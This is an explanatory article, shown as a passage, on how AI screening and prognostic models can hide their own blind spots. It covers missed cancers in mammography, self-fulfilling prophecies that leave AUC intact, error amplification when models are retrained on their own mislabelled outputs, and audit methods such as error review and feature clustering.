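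|---|---|---|
| True negative | Nothing that called for a recall | 19 (41%) |
| Minimal signs, non-specific | Vague findings that did not justify a recall | 9 (20%) |
| Minimal signs, significant | Subtle findings that would not necessarily justify a recall | 10 (22%) |
| False negative | An obvious finding, so probably a reader's error | 8 (17%) |

Radiologists had read these screens without AI, so the classes describe human misses. The researchers later ran Transpara on the images, and it gave a low score to 19 of the 46. Of those 19, twelve were true negatives, one was a false negative, and six had minimal signs that neither the radiologists nor the software had flagged. Those six are the most likely to reflect a weakness that people and software share, but six cases are too few to establish one.

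In this kind of review, reviewers will tend to excuse a blind spot for cancers that look faint, because they judge a miss by whether a radiologist would have recalled the woman. Seven of the eight false negatives looked like masses on the screening images, compared with three of the 10 cancers with significant minimal signs. If a model regularly missed faint distortions, reviewers would put most of those cancers in the minimal-sign classes, where no single case looks like an error. Someone would have to compare many such cases to see the pattern.

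How a cancer is classified also depends on who reviews the earlier mammogram. At the UK site, reviewers judged that mammogram normal or benign in 87% of invasive interval cancers. Almost all the others were visible only with hindsight, and the reviewers called just one clearly malignant. Part of the difference from Bergen must come from the UK site's three-year screening interval, which gives new tumours more time to appear. But the review method also matters. In a systematic review cited by Moshina and colleagues, the share of reader errors ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the method. A programme could therefore learn little about its software from a steady 15% share of "missed" cancers unless the reviewers and their rules had also stayed the same.

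### When a human reader drops out or defers

In a programme with two human readers, the second can catch what the first has missed. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software. The new pairing found 231 cancers that the two people had missed, although Warren and colleagues found that much of this early detection disappeared when real readers settled disagreements between the human and the software. The pairing also missed 40 cancers that the two people had found, of which 35 were high-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade in situ.

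The researchers could count the 40 women only because two people had read every mammogram years before. Once a programme replaces the second reader with software, nobody knows which women that reader would have recalled. In such a programme, the 40 women would receive normal results, and their cancers would enter the records only if they were diagnosed later. The trial evidence on overall benefit would still hold, but the programme would have lost its most direct way of finding out which cancers the software misses.

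People can also discard a correct result, as the pairs of readers in the London study did for 93 women with cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of those cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. Three-quarters of the women had earlier mammograms, which the readers could see but the software did not use, so an unchanged appearance may have reassured the readers. They were right to overrule the software far more often, dismissing 2,307 of its 3,124 mistaken recalls. But until a cancer is found, the records count a correct flag that a reader dismissed as one of the software's false alarms.

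The opposite risk is that a reader trusts a low score and looks less carefully. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined how second readers respond to a first opinion. Four radiologists each read mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with the first reader's marks on the images. The first reader was another radiologist in about half the cases and Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI system, in the rest, and the second readers did not always know which. Hera-MI, which makes Breast-SlimView, employed one of the researchers.

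| Readings of breasts with cancer | Second reader found it | Second reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader had found it | 303 | 13 (4%) |
| First reader had missed it | 20 | 32 (62%) |

Second readers missed a cancer in 45 readings, and in 32 of those the first reader had missed it too. The second readers may have deferred to the first, but two independent readers would also tend to miss the same cancers because some are hard to see. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group of second readers who worked without marks.

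The reported figures imply that the AI was the first reader in 16 of the 32 shared misses and a radiologist was in the other 16. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Given the totals, that means 29 of the 45 misses followed an AI reading and 16 followed a radiologist's. The 13 misses that were not shared were all cancers that the AI had marked and the second reader had dismissed, so subtracting them from the 29 leaves 16 shared with the AI.

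In other ways the readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When first opinions were equally correct, those from the AI had about twice the odds of leading to a correct final decision. Readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who had made them and 13.6% when they did not. But most of the advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms, so it is weak evidence about whether readers would catch a cancer that the AI had left unmarked.

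Sossavi and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and with Swedish trial data in which AI flags carried less weight at consensus meetings than radiologists' flags. Reliance evidently varies with the task, the way a programme presents the software's output, and the setting. More than a third of the women in Sossavi's study had cancer, so readers had good reason to search every image. In routine screening, only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening will find, and a reader who sees low scores repeatedly turn out to be correct may search less. If so, the file will contain two normal readings of the same mammogram, and the second will look like independent confirmation of the first.

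### Harm that leaves accuracy intact

Even complete records can be falsely reassuring. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm a group of patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. The paper is about prognosis, or predicting how a patient will fare, and its main example is a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer.

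A hospital wants to spare some of these patients the side effects of treatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good forecast. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the forecast looks better than before. With invented numbers, and 100 patients in each group, the change might look like this:

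| Invented example | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours have it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups. Someone who judged the new policy by the AUC would call it a success.

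The proof covers a simple case. The model uses one feature with two values, and treatment and outcome are each yes-or-no. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they use a threshold on the model's prediction to treat one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. If they treat the group with the better predicted survival, and treatment doesn't reduce the chance of survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall, regardless of how accurate the model was before it was introduced.

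A change in AUC doesn't by itself show whether a model has helped or harmed patients. If doctors previously treated nobody and now treat patients at high risk of a heart attack, a successful treatment prevents some of the predicted heart attacks and the AUC falls. A hospital that then withdrew the model for poor accuracy would end a useful policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks. A model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors act on it has changed no outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because the changes had no effect.

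*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts certain patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. The hospital would also fail to notice if improvements in the machine had made it worth using for them.

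### How far the result applies to diagnosis

Withholding radiotherapy changes whether a patient survives. With a diagnostic model, withholding a recall doesn't change whether a woman has cancer today, but it does change whether the cancer is recorded.

The proof can still be adapted to screening if the "treatment" is a radiologist's reading and the "outcome" is a recorded cancer. Suppose radiologists used to read every image and now read only those with high scores. A reading can only add cancers to the record, so fewer cancers are recorded in the low-scoring group when radiologists stop reading its images. The model then separates the two groups in the records at least as well as before. In the Norwegian test of Vara's software described earlier, 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found were in the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations. If nobody had read those examinations, the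 107 cancers would not have been screen-detected, and the share of screen-detected cancers above the cut-off would have risen from 98.2% to 100%.

This adaptation needs two qualifications. First, some of the 107 cancers would surface later, and each one that someone traced to the original screen would count against the model. Later diagnoses can therefore partly correct the record, to a degree that depends on follow-up, whereas the radiotherapy example has no such correction. Second, the proof compares groups that the model can distinguish, but a blind spot may lie inside the low-scoring group, among cancers whose appearance the model never learned to recognise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues left groups defined by such unmeasured features to later work.

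*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. It argues that both kinds interfere with learning, because doctors can't tell whether the prediction was right or whether acting on it made it appear so. A missed cancer has elements of both. The record shows no cancer, consistent with the model's low score, although the woman has the disease, and if the delay lets the tumour spread, her prospects get worse.

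### Why monitoring reassures

Programmes monitor software after they install it, but they learn about missed cancers last. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software on live examinations at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. After about two weeks, they found that it was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

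They had to use the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. It gives a sensible early warning of too many false alarms, but it can't reveal a rare blind spot. At a recall rate of 4%, the invented programme of 100,000 women recalls 4,000. A model that found 40% of the 30 uncommon cancers would recall only about 16 fewer women than one that found 92%. Raising the threshold to reduce recalls can also cause new misses, which take far longer to appear than the fall in false alarms.

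When the researchers counted only cancers found during the screening episode, the AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the live test and the older data. The live test had 73 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues noted that two months of data from two services were too little for firm conclusions about subgroups. Human readers found those 73 cancers without seeing the software's results. In a programme where no one reads images with low scores, the software would influence which cancers were found and counted in the AUC.

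Van Amsterdam and colleagues wrote that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring dealt mainly with predictive performance at the time. A screening model's blind spot would show up in later diagnoses among women with low scores. In a British programme, those diagnoses take up to 39 months to collect, and they cover only the cancers found by then.

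## How does retraining on outcome data reinforce the error?

Diagnostic models may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients. During the first wave of COVID-19, such changes altered the pattern of hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One hospital temporarily switched its alerts off, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Developers usually update outdated models by retraining them on more recent records. But if doctors have been using a model, those records include patients it helped to sort. If the model missed a woman's cancer and nobody traced it, her mammogram enters the new training data labelled as healthy.

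Researchers call a prediction "performative" when it can influence the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such predictions, distinguishes a model feedback loop from an outcome feedback loop. In a model feedback loop, the training or validation data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the patient's outcome, which then enters later training. A missed cancer mainly creates a model feedback loop, because the model's score affects whether anyone finds the disease.

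### A label rule for missed cancers

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, define error amplification as the deterioration of a model when developers update it with data that its own predictions have corrupted. They wrote their rule for false alarms. When the model wrongly flags a patient, the record changes to match the prediction with probability p. They add that the results are symmetrical, so the same reasoning applies if missed cases change the labels instead. For a missed cancer, the rule becomes:

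recorded label = "healthy", with probability p, if the model misses a cancer

recorded label = the truth, in every other case

Here p is the probability that no one traces a missed cancer back to the original image. If p is 1, the records contain only the cancers that the model found. If p is 0, someone traces every miss, and all the labels are correct.

Developers then train a new model on the recorded labels, put it into use, and later do the same again:

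model t + 1 = the model with the lowest average loss on labels recorded while model t was in use

Suppose a network can't tell apart 1,000 mammograms that show a faint distortion, and 50 of them show a cancer. With correct labels, the loss is lowest when the network scores them all 0.05. If an earlier model missed 30 of the 50 and the records list those women as healthy, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.02. Retraining on these records pushes the scores for these cancers further below the threshold for recall. The new model will probably miss more of them, and the cancers it misses will be labeled healthy in the next round of training.

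Developers can't discover this with a silent trial, in which a model runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its outputs. Because the scores can't influence clinicians' decisions, they can't corrupt the labels. The live test of Google's software in London was a silent trial. It could show how the software performed on new images, but not how it would affect the records once programmes relied on it.

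### Simulations with intensive-care records

The same four researchers had simulated a loop of this kind two years earlier. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used models that predicted which patients would die, and records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The records came from MIMIC-IV, the collection also used in the 2022 study. In the scenario the researchers imagined, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors therefore switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies, so the record matches the prediction.

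The researchers simulated this by taking old records and changing the labels of survivors whom the model had wrongly flagged. They changed only these labels, reasoning that a patient wrongly predicted to live would still be treated and die anyway. In the main experiments, the simulated doctors followed every prediction, which makes the test severe. About 10% of the patients died, so a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors would cause another 18% of all patients to be recorded as dead.

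The 2020 study first compared a model that the researchers kept updating with one trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. The updated model did much better when the labels were correct, but worse when they were corrupted. A hospital can't avoid the problem simply by never updating its model, because the model would fall behind as care changes.

The AUC did not reveal the rise in false alarms. In one experiment, the researchers reset the threshold after each update so that, according to the records, the model would wrongly flag 20% of survivors. Because the records already contained the model's errors, the true false-alarm rate kept rising, while the AUC on correctly labelled patients stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the threshold had moved to the wrong place in that order.

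The researchers also tested several ways of updating the model. False alarms rose fastest when they adjusted it slightly after each batch of patients, using only that batch. A full refit is more thorough because it adjusts the current model many times, but refitting on the past year's data alone was also among the worst methods. False alarms rose most slowly when the original training records stayed in the data, because their labels date from before anyone used the model and so counteract the corrupted ones. Retraining on the past year alone is sound only when the labels are correct. Earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended it because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its computer system.

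In 2022, Adam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how often they updated a model that predicted people's incomes. When they kept all the data, frequent small updates did no more harm than occasional large ones. When they discarded the oldest records at each update, frequent updates did significantly more harm once the original records were gone.

The choice of threshold also affected how quickly the intensive-care model deteriorated. Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which balances sensitivity against the share of flags that are correct. That threshold wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A higher threshold wrongly flagged 9%, and although its F1 score was slightly lower at first, it gave better results on average after 2002. For a cancer model whose misses corrupt the labels, a lower threshold is safer because it produces fewer misses,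 but it also means recalling more healthy women.

The researchers tested whether a model's size mattered by comparing networks with zero to four hidden layers, the layers of calculation between the input and the final score. When the model wrongly flagged 10% of survivors, size made no clear difference. At 20%, the larger networks deteriorated much faster than the smallest. A large network can fit individual wrong labels that a simple one has to average out. Standard techniques that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its training data slowed the deterioration considerably. With correct labels and enough data, however, the largest network outperformed the simplest.

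A further experiment compared two ways of halving the number of corrupted labels. One set a stricter threshold, so that the model wrongly flagged 10% of survivors instead of 20%. The other kept the threshold and corrected a random half of the errors, which worked considerably better. A stricter threshold removes only the errors closest to it and leaves the model's most confident errors in place, whereas random correction removes some of both. In screening, lowering the threshold would catch cancers that the model had narrowly missed. Tracing missed cancers by other means could also find those with the lowest scores, which are the most likely to be in a blind spot.

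Doctors who don't always follow the model also slow the loop. In the 2020 study, Adam and colleagues simulated doctors who used the model's prediction between 50% and 90% of the time and their own judgement otherwise. False alarms rose more slowly than when doctors always followed the model, and the model's error rate mattered more than the doctors' own.

Once a model's wrong labels are in the data, they are hard to find, because they agree with the model by definition and so don't look like mistakes. The 2022 study tested methods that look for mislabelled cases, for example by checking whether a model improves when a case is left out. On income data, these methods found randomly mislabelled cases more easily than cases the model itself had mislabelled. On credit data, no method found the model's own mislabelled cases better than chance.

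These results show that a loop can occur under the stated assumptions, but not how fast a cancer model would deteriorate. Survivors made up nine-tenths of the intensive-care patients, so false alarms could corrupt a large share of the labels. In screening, a miss can corrupt only the label of a woman with cancer. The model in the earlier invented example finds 89.4% of cancers. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and nobody traces the missed cases, about 0.06% of all labels would be wrong, compared with 18% in the intensive-care simulation. Such a model's average performance might hardly change.

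Among cancers with the rare presentation, though, 60% would have the wrong label, so the damage would be concentrated in a small group. Neither study looked for this, because both measured performance across all patients, not by subclass. Applying their results to a blind spot is an inference, but a reasonable one given how mislabelling affected subclasses in the experiments by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

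### Worse, stuck or better: an invented example

A simple equation shows what decides the direction of the loop. Like the earlier worked examples, it is invented and describes no real system. Take a model that finds 40% of cancers with a rare presentation, and suppose that a model trained on complete labels would find 70%. Assume that its sensitivity rises in proportion to the share of these cancers that the training data label correctly:

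next sensitivity = 0.70 × [s + (1 − s)c]

Here s is the model's current sensitivity, and c is the share of missed cancers that someone later traces to the original image, so c equals 1 − p in the label rule. The expression in square brackets is the share of all these cancers that the records label as cancer. If the model finds 40 out of 100 and someone traces 18 of the 60 misses, the records label 58 as cancer, and the next model finds 0.70 × 58%, or 41%.

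| Invented example: share of misses traced | Now | After one retraining | After two | After three | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 28% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 65% | 40% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 62% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The same retraining procedure can therefore worsen a blind spot, leave it unchanged or largely correct it, depending on how many misses come to light. A model's sensitivity stays at 40% only if the records label 57% of these cancers correctly, since 0.70 × 57% is 40%. Out of every 100 of these cancers, the model finds 40, so 17 of the 60 it misses must come to light. This puts the break-even value of c at about 0.29 (17/60).

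Setting the next sensitivity equal to the present one gives the end point:

end point = 0.70c / (0.30 + 0.70c)

This formula does not include the model's present sensitivity, so starting with a higher sensitivity does not raise the level it eventually reaches. A model that began by finding 60% of these cancers would also gradually fall to 41% if only 30% of its misses were ever traced.

The case with 30% tracing may be the most deceptive. Sensitivity stays at about 41% through every update, so developers might conclude that the presentation is simply hard to see. With complete labels, the same kind of model would find 70% of these cancers.

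The programme's own figures would not show how many of these cancers the model misses. At any end point above zero, the model's apparent sensitivity, calculated from the recorded cancers, is 70%, whether it really finds 41%, 60% or 65% of them. This is because a lower tracing rate reduces both the number of cancers found and the number recorded. With no tracing, apparent sensitivity is 100% in every round, including the one in which true sensitivity reaches 14%.

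A human reader can change the outcome. Suppose a radiologist reads the low-scoring images without seeing their scores and catches half of the cancers that the model misses. If 30% of the remaining misses still surface later, c rises from 0.30 to 0.65 and the end point from 41% to 60%. A reader who had trouble with the same faint images and caught only a fifth of the misses would raise c to 0.44 and the end point to 51%. The effect on the loop depends on how often the reader finds cancers that the model misses, and a reader with good overall sensitivity may still find few of those.

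The equation assumes that developers discard their old data at each update. Suppose instead that they keep the original training set and add an equally large batch of new records each time. With no tracing, sensitivity falls from 40% to 34%, 31% and 28% over three updates, compared with 28%, 20% and 14% when the old data are discarded. Keeping the old labels slows the decline, as it did in the intensive-care simulations, but does not stop it.

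The equation also simplifies training. Sensitivity may not rise in proportion to the share of correct labels, and c may change over time. If the next screen finds a cancer that the model missed, the later mammogram gives the next model a correctly labelled, though easier, example of that presentation. The equation is useful for showing that c matters, but not for forecasting any system's sensitivity.

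### When treatment changes the label

A model's correct predictions can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with data from about 130,000 patients in two American hospital systems in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023). If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors step up treatment, and the patient survives, the record links the danger signs to survival. After enough cases like this, a new model trained on the records learns to give those signs less weight.

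*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* uses the term "negative feedback loop" for cases where a successful intervention makes the model's prediction look like an error. In a positive feedback loop, the recorded outcome confirms the prediction.

| | The model is wrong and doctors follow it | The model is right and treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care example | It wrongly predicts death, and the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment | It correctly warns of death, and treatment saves the patient |
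| Recorded outcome | Agrees with the prediction | Contradicts the prediction |
| What a new model may learn | To repeat the error | To ignore a real danger sign |
| In cancer screening | A missed cancer stays in the records as healthy | A cancer the model finds stays in the records as cancer |

Vaid and colleagues divided the intensive-care records into ten periods and retrained the model after each. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented a death. In one simulation, only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, but a single retraining still lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings. I.M. Matters reports that in the published study, one retraining reduced the model's specificity by 9% to 39%.

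That is a large effect for so few changed labels, and successful treatment may not account for all of it. The simulation also assumed that neglect killed 1% of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. If about a tenth of the patients would have died anyway, neglect would change roughly as many labels as the prevented deaths.

A model can also damage the data used to train a different model. In another simulation, doctors first used software that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of those 404 deaths became survivals, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. By the same logic, a hospital that switched to another company's cancer software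 might still have the first product's blind spot if the new developer trained on records the first product had helped create.

Vaid and colleagues wrote that diagnostic models are immune to inverted labels because treatment can't change a diagnosis that has already been made. This is true of the cancers a model finds, since a biopsy confirms them and their labels stay correct however well treatment works. But the cancers the model misses were never diagnosed, so their labels can still be wrong. In screening, the main danger is therefore the kind of label corruption that Adam and colleagues described.

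Vaid and colleagues argued that the earlier work unrealistically assumed that doctors would neglect patients and rigidly follow wrong predictions. This criticism is fair for intensive care, where doctors watch their patients closely and can see that a prediction is wrong, but it is weaker for screening. Under the rule tested in Spain, no radiologist reads an examination that the software rates low-risk. The programme therefore always follows those predictions, and nobody has a reason to question them if the woman has no symptoms.

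Developers still have reason to retrain their models. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an account of the study from the hospital system where several of the researchers worked, says that retraining can help at first by adapting a model to new conditions. But it is hard to tell a real change in the patients from a change that the model caused. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this as a problem that still needs research, and warns that updates could remove useful signals from a model that had been working well.

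### How missed diagnoses distort knowledge of a disease

A similar loop can form without software. Doctors learn what a disease looks like from studies of diagnosed patients and use that knowledge to diagnose new ones. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis*, a 2024 simulation study, modeled doctors who diagnose severe cases more readily than mild ones. The mild cases they miss are left out of the evidence, so researchers underestimate how common the disease is and how much it varies.

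Suppose half the patients with a disease have a mild form, and doctors diagnose 90% of the severe cases but only 30% of the mild ones. Out of 100 patients, the records would contain 45 severe cases and 15 mild ones. The disease would appear 40% rarer than it is, and three-quarters of cases would appear severe. A doctor who learned from those records would have less reason to suspect the disease in a patient with mild symptoms, so the next set of records could be even more skewed toward severe cases.

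The simulations also covered differences between groups of patients. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, that group may appear to have a lower risk in the data, and doctors may then look for the disease even less in that group. The difference in diagnosis rates could come from a real difference in risk, the way the disease presents, the diagnostic process, or a mixture of these. Records of diagnosed patients alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

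The labels for a cancer model may be missing some cancers even before anyone installs the software. Radiologists who have learned mostly from clear masses may overlook more of the faint distortions, and retraining can preserve those omissions.

### When AI writes the record

Software can influence the records more directly by writing them. Some hospitals already use generative AI, which produces new text or images, to draft reports and notes, and developers may train later models on those documents. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when each generation of a model learns only from text the previous generation wrote.

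The researchers trained a language model on 216,307 real radiology reports to write similar ones. For each later generation, they started again from the original language model and trained it only on the artificial reports from the previous generation. After four rounds, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 different words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. A finding that disappears from one generation's reports can't return in the next, because the new model is never trained on a real report that mentions it.

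The models became more confident as this happened. In a related test on 790 clinical notes, each generation predicted text like its own more easily, but the models became much worse at predicting real notes. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly, rose from 17 to 787 on real notes. A developer who checked the model only on recent, artificial notes would have thought it was improving.

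An experiment with chest X-rays is closer to cancer diagnosis. He et al. trained a model to write reports from 9,781 images. Every generation of the model was trained on the same real images, but from the second generation on, the previous model wrote the reports. The share of reports that stated there were no acute findings when the image showed a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The real images didn't prevent the decline, because the model was learning to match them to increasingly uniform text.

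The loss of variety is consistent across the experiments, but the size of the effect on any one diagnosis is uncertain because some of the figures conflict. In one analysis, the model's detection rate for collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the last model reported a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images, yet it was also said to have classified 95.2% of images as normal.

The experiments were also more extreme than hospital practice, where people still write or check many records. When the researchers mixed real reports into the training data, the models deteriorated less. Two doctors who edited a sample of artificial discharge summaries rewrote 57% of the content in the first generation and about 88% in the third and fourth. In a hospital, corrections like these would keep at least some errors out of the record.

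The danger for cancer models is greatest where labels come from written reports, as they did for MammoDiff. The report-drafting system for mammograms described earlier recognised no asymmetries. If a radiologist signed one of its drafts without adding a missing asymmetry, a developer who later took labels from the reports would record the image as having none, and that label would seem to confirm the system's original omission.

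### Has anyone observed the loop in a hospital?

The closest evidence comes from CHARTwatch, an early-warning model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, examined 100 consecutive alerts using clinician surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on an alert when they agreed with it.

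This confirms one step in the chain, since a model's output was associated with different decisions in a working hospital. The researchers then used these findings to simulate retraining. They tried several rates at which an alert might save a patient who would otherwise have deteriorated or died, and judged that 10% best matched their observations. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

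The effect is much smaller than in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, where the AUC fell by nearly a tenth after one retraining even though only 5% of warnings prevented a death. The two studies used different models, patients and outcomes, and no one has worked out which difference matters most. Colacci's estimate draws on real alerts, but the retraining was still simulated, and the patients were ones whom a correct alert might have saved. The study doesn't measure what happens when a model misses a disease and the miss becomes a training label.

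There is at least one example from a system in use outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of Zestimate, the tool that the American property website Zillow uses to estimate house prices. The analysis found that the tool amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after it had overestimated them.

There seems to be no documented case of a cancer model whose blind spot grew or persisted because developers retrained it on its own misses. This is weak reassurance, because such a case would be hard to recognise. Someone would need to know which version of the model scored each woman, which records the developers used to train the next version, and which cancers both versions missed. As in the invented example, the programme's own sensitivity figures could look stable throughout.

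A simpler reason the loop may not have happened yet is that radiologists still read every examination in the German programme and in the MASAI and Spanish trials, so a low score alone could not keep a cancer out of the records.

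## How can a blind spot be found before harmed patients reveal it?

While radiologists still read every examination, they find many of the cancers that a model misses, and those cancers get a correct label. Developers and hospitals can use these labels to look for a blind spot before they let the software rule out cancer without a radiologist. Some methods work only if a doctor already suspects which group of cases the model misses. Others search for that group in the model's errors or in the images themselves.

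*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) is a detailed example of such a search. It compared the Adelaide hip model described earlier with five radiologists on 200 X-rays of broken hips and 200 of unbroken ones. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At the model's chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity was 99.5%, and no doctor in the study beat it on either. The researchers then audited the model by looking for the worst mistakes it could make.

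### Labelling the subclasses in advance

Part of the audit was to list the forms of the disease and label every fracture in the test set by form. Only the test images need these labels, so this takes much less work than relabelling the training data. A radiologist defined the categories by where the bone had broken and how far the pieces had moved, from "subtle" (almost no step in the bone's outline) to "severe" (a shift of more than half the bone's width).

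This breakdown did not reveal that the model had missed one fracture in which the bone was plainly displaced. The model's AUC was at least 0.96 for every type of fracture, and it was lower than the radiologists' only for the nine subtle ones (0.964 against 0.982). For both moderately and severely displaced fractures, it was 1.000 to three decimal places. The missed fracture must therefore have scored higher than nearly all the healthy hips but below the threshold of 0.62. Anyone who labels subclasses should also calculate the sensitivity for each one at the threshold the hospital will use.

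The threshold caused a bigger problem on X-rays from Stanford University. The AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the same threshold fell to 75%, so the model missed 10 of 40 fractures. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4% and reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new patients.

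Labelling in advance can only expose groups that somebody has thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note in their 2020 paper on hidden stratification that even a good list of groups can become outdated when a new treatment changes how patients look on a scan. Labels also can't reveal errors on images that researchers exclude. The Adelaide team excluded 27% of its hip images because they showed metal implants, so the audit provides no evidence about fractures in hips with implants.

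### Reviewing the errors

A reviewer can instead look for something in common among the cases the model got wrong. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains in the collapsed-lung data this way. For the Adelaide model, a radiologist examined all ten errors it made on the 400 X-rays (nine missed fractures and one false alarm).

Several showed abnormal bones or joints, which were not on the original list. The researchers searched the test set again and found six such X-rays, some with Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone, and some with severe deformities of the ball of the hip joint. The model was wrong on three of the six, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. The counts imply that two of the three errors were missed fractures and the third was the model's only false alarm.

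With only six cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 12% to 88%. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 X-rays, a given group of six would have included at least three of them about once in 4,600 tries. But this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the radiologist picked the group after seeing the errors, and a person looking at ten errors can find many things that some of them share. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this and describe the audit as a way to discover possible weaknesses, not to prove them.

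The next step is to test the model on new cases from the suspected group. Ten new X-rays of abnormal hips would usually be enough. A model that is wrong on half of such X-rays would make at least two errors in 99% of these tests, while a model with the average error rate would do so in only 2.5%. If abnormal bones were as common as in the audit, the researchers would need about 670 more X-rays to find ten that show them.

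The displaced fracture is harder to interpret. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the model, suggested that it relied mainly on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. Doctors also check this edge, because it normally forms a smooth curve with the pelvis. In the missed case, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the inner edge still appeared to follow a normal curve. The model may have classified the hip as intact because of this curve. The researchers drew no firm conclusion from a single error, and heat maps can be misleading.

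An error review is more likely to reveal a blind spot when the reviewer has more misses to compare. In the invented test of 200 cancers described earlier, the model would miss about 21, including six with the rare presentation. That presentation would make up 5% of the cancers but 29% of the misses, and an attentive radiologist might well notice the difference. If it made up only 1% of the cancers, the reviewer would see one such miss, which is too few to show a pattern.

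### Sorting the images automatically

Algorithms can take over some of the searching. Before a network produces its score, it converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. These lists can be treated as positions in a space with many dimensions, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together. Clustering divides this space into groups. A common method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its images and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each step reduces this total or leaves it the same:

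total = Σᵢ (distance from image i to the centre of its group)²

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to images of one diagnosis at a time, dividing them into two, three, four or five clusters. For each number of clusters, they chose the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate, ignoring any cluster with 100 images or fewer. They then kept the pair whose centres were farthest apart. The algorithm had no information about drains or metal.

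| Diagnosis and subclass | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung: with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal limb: with metal | 29% | 26% | 11% |
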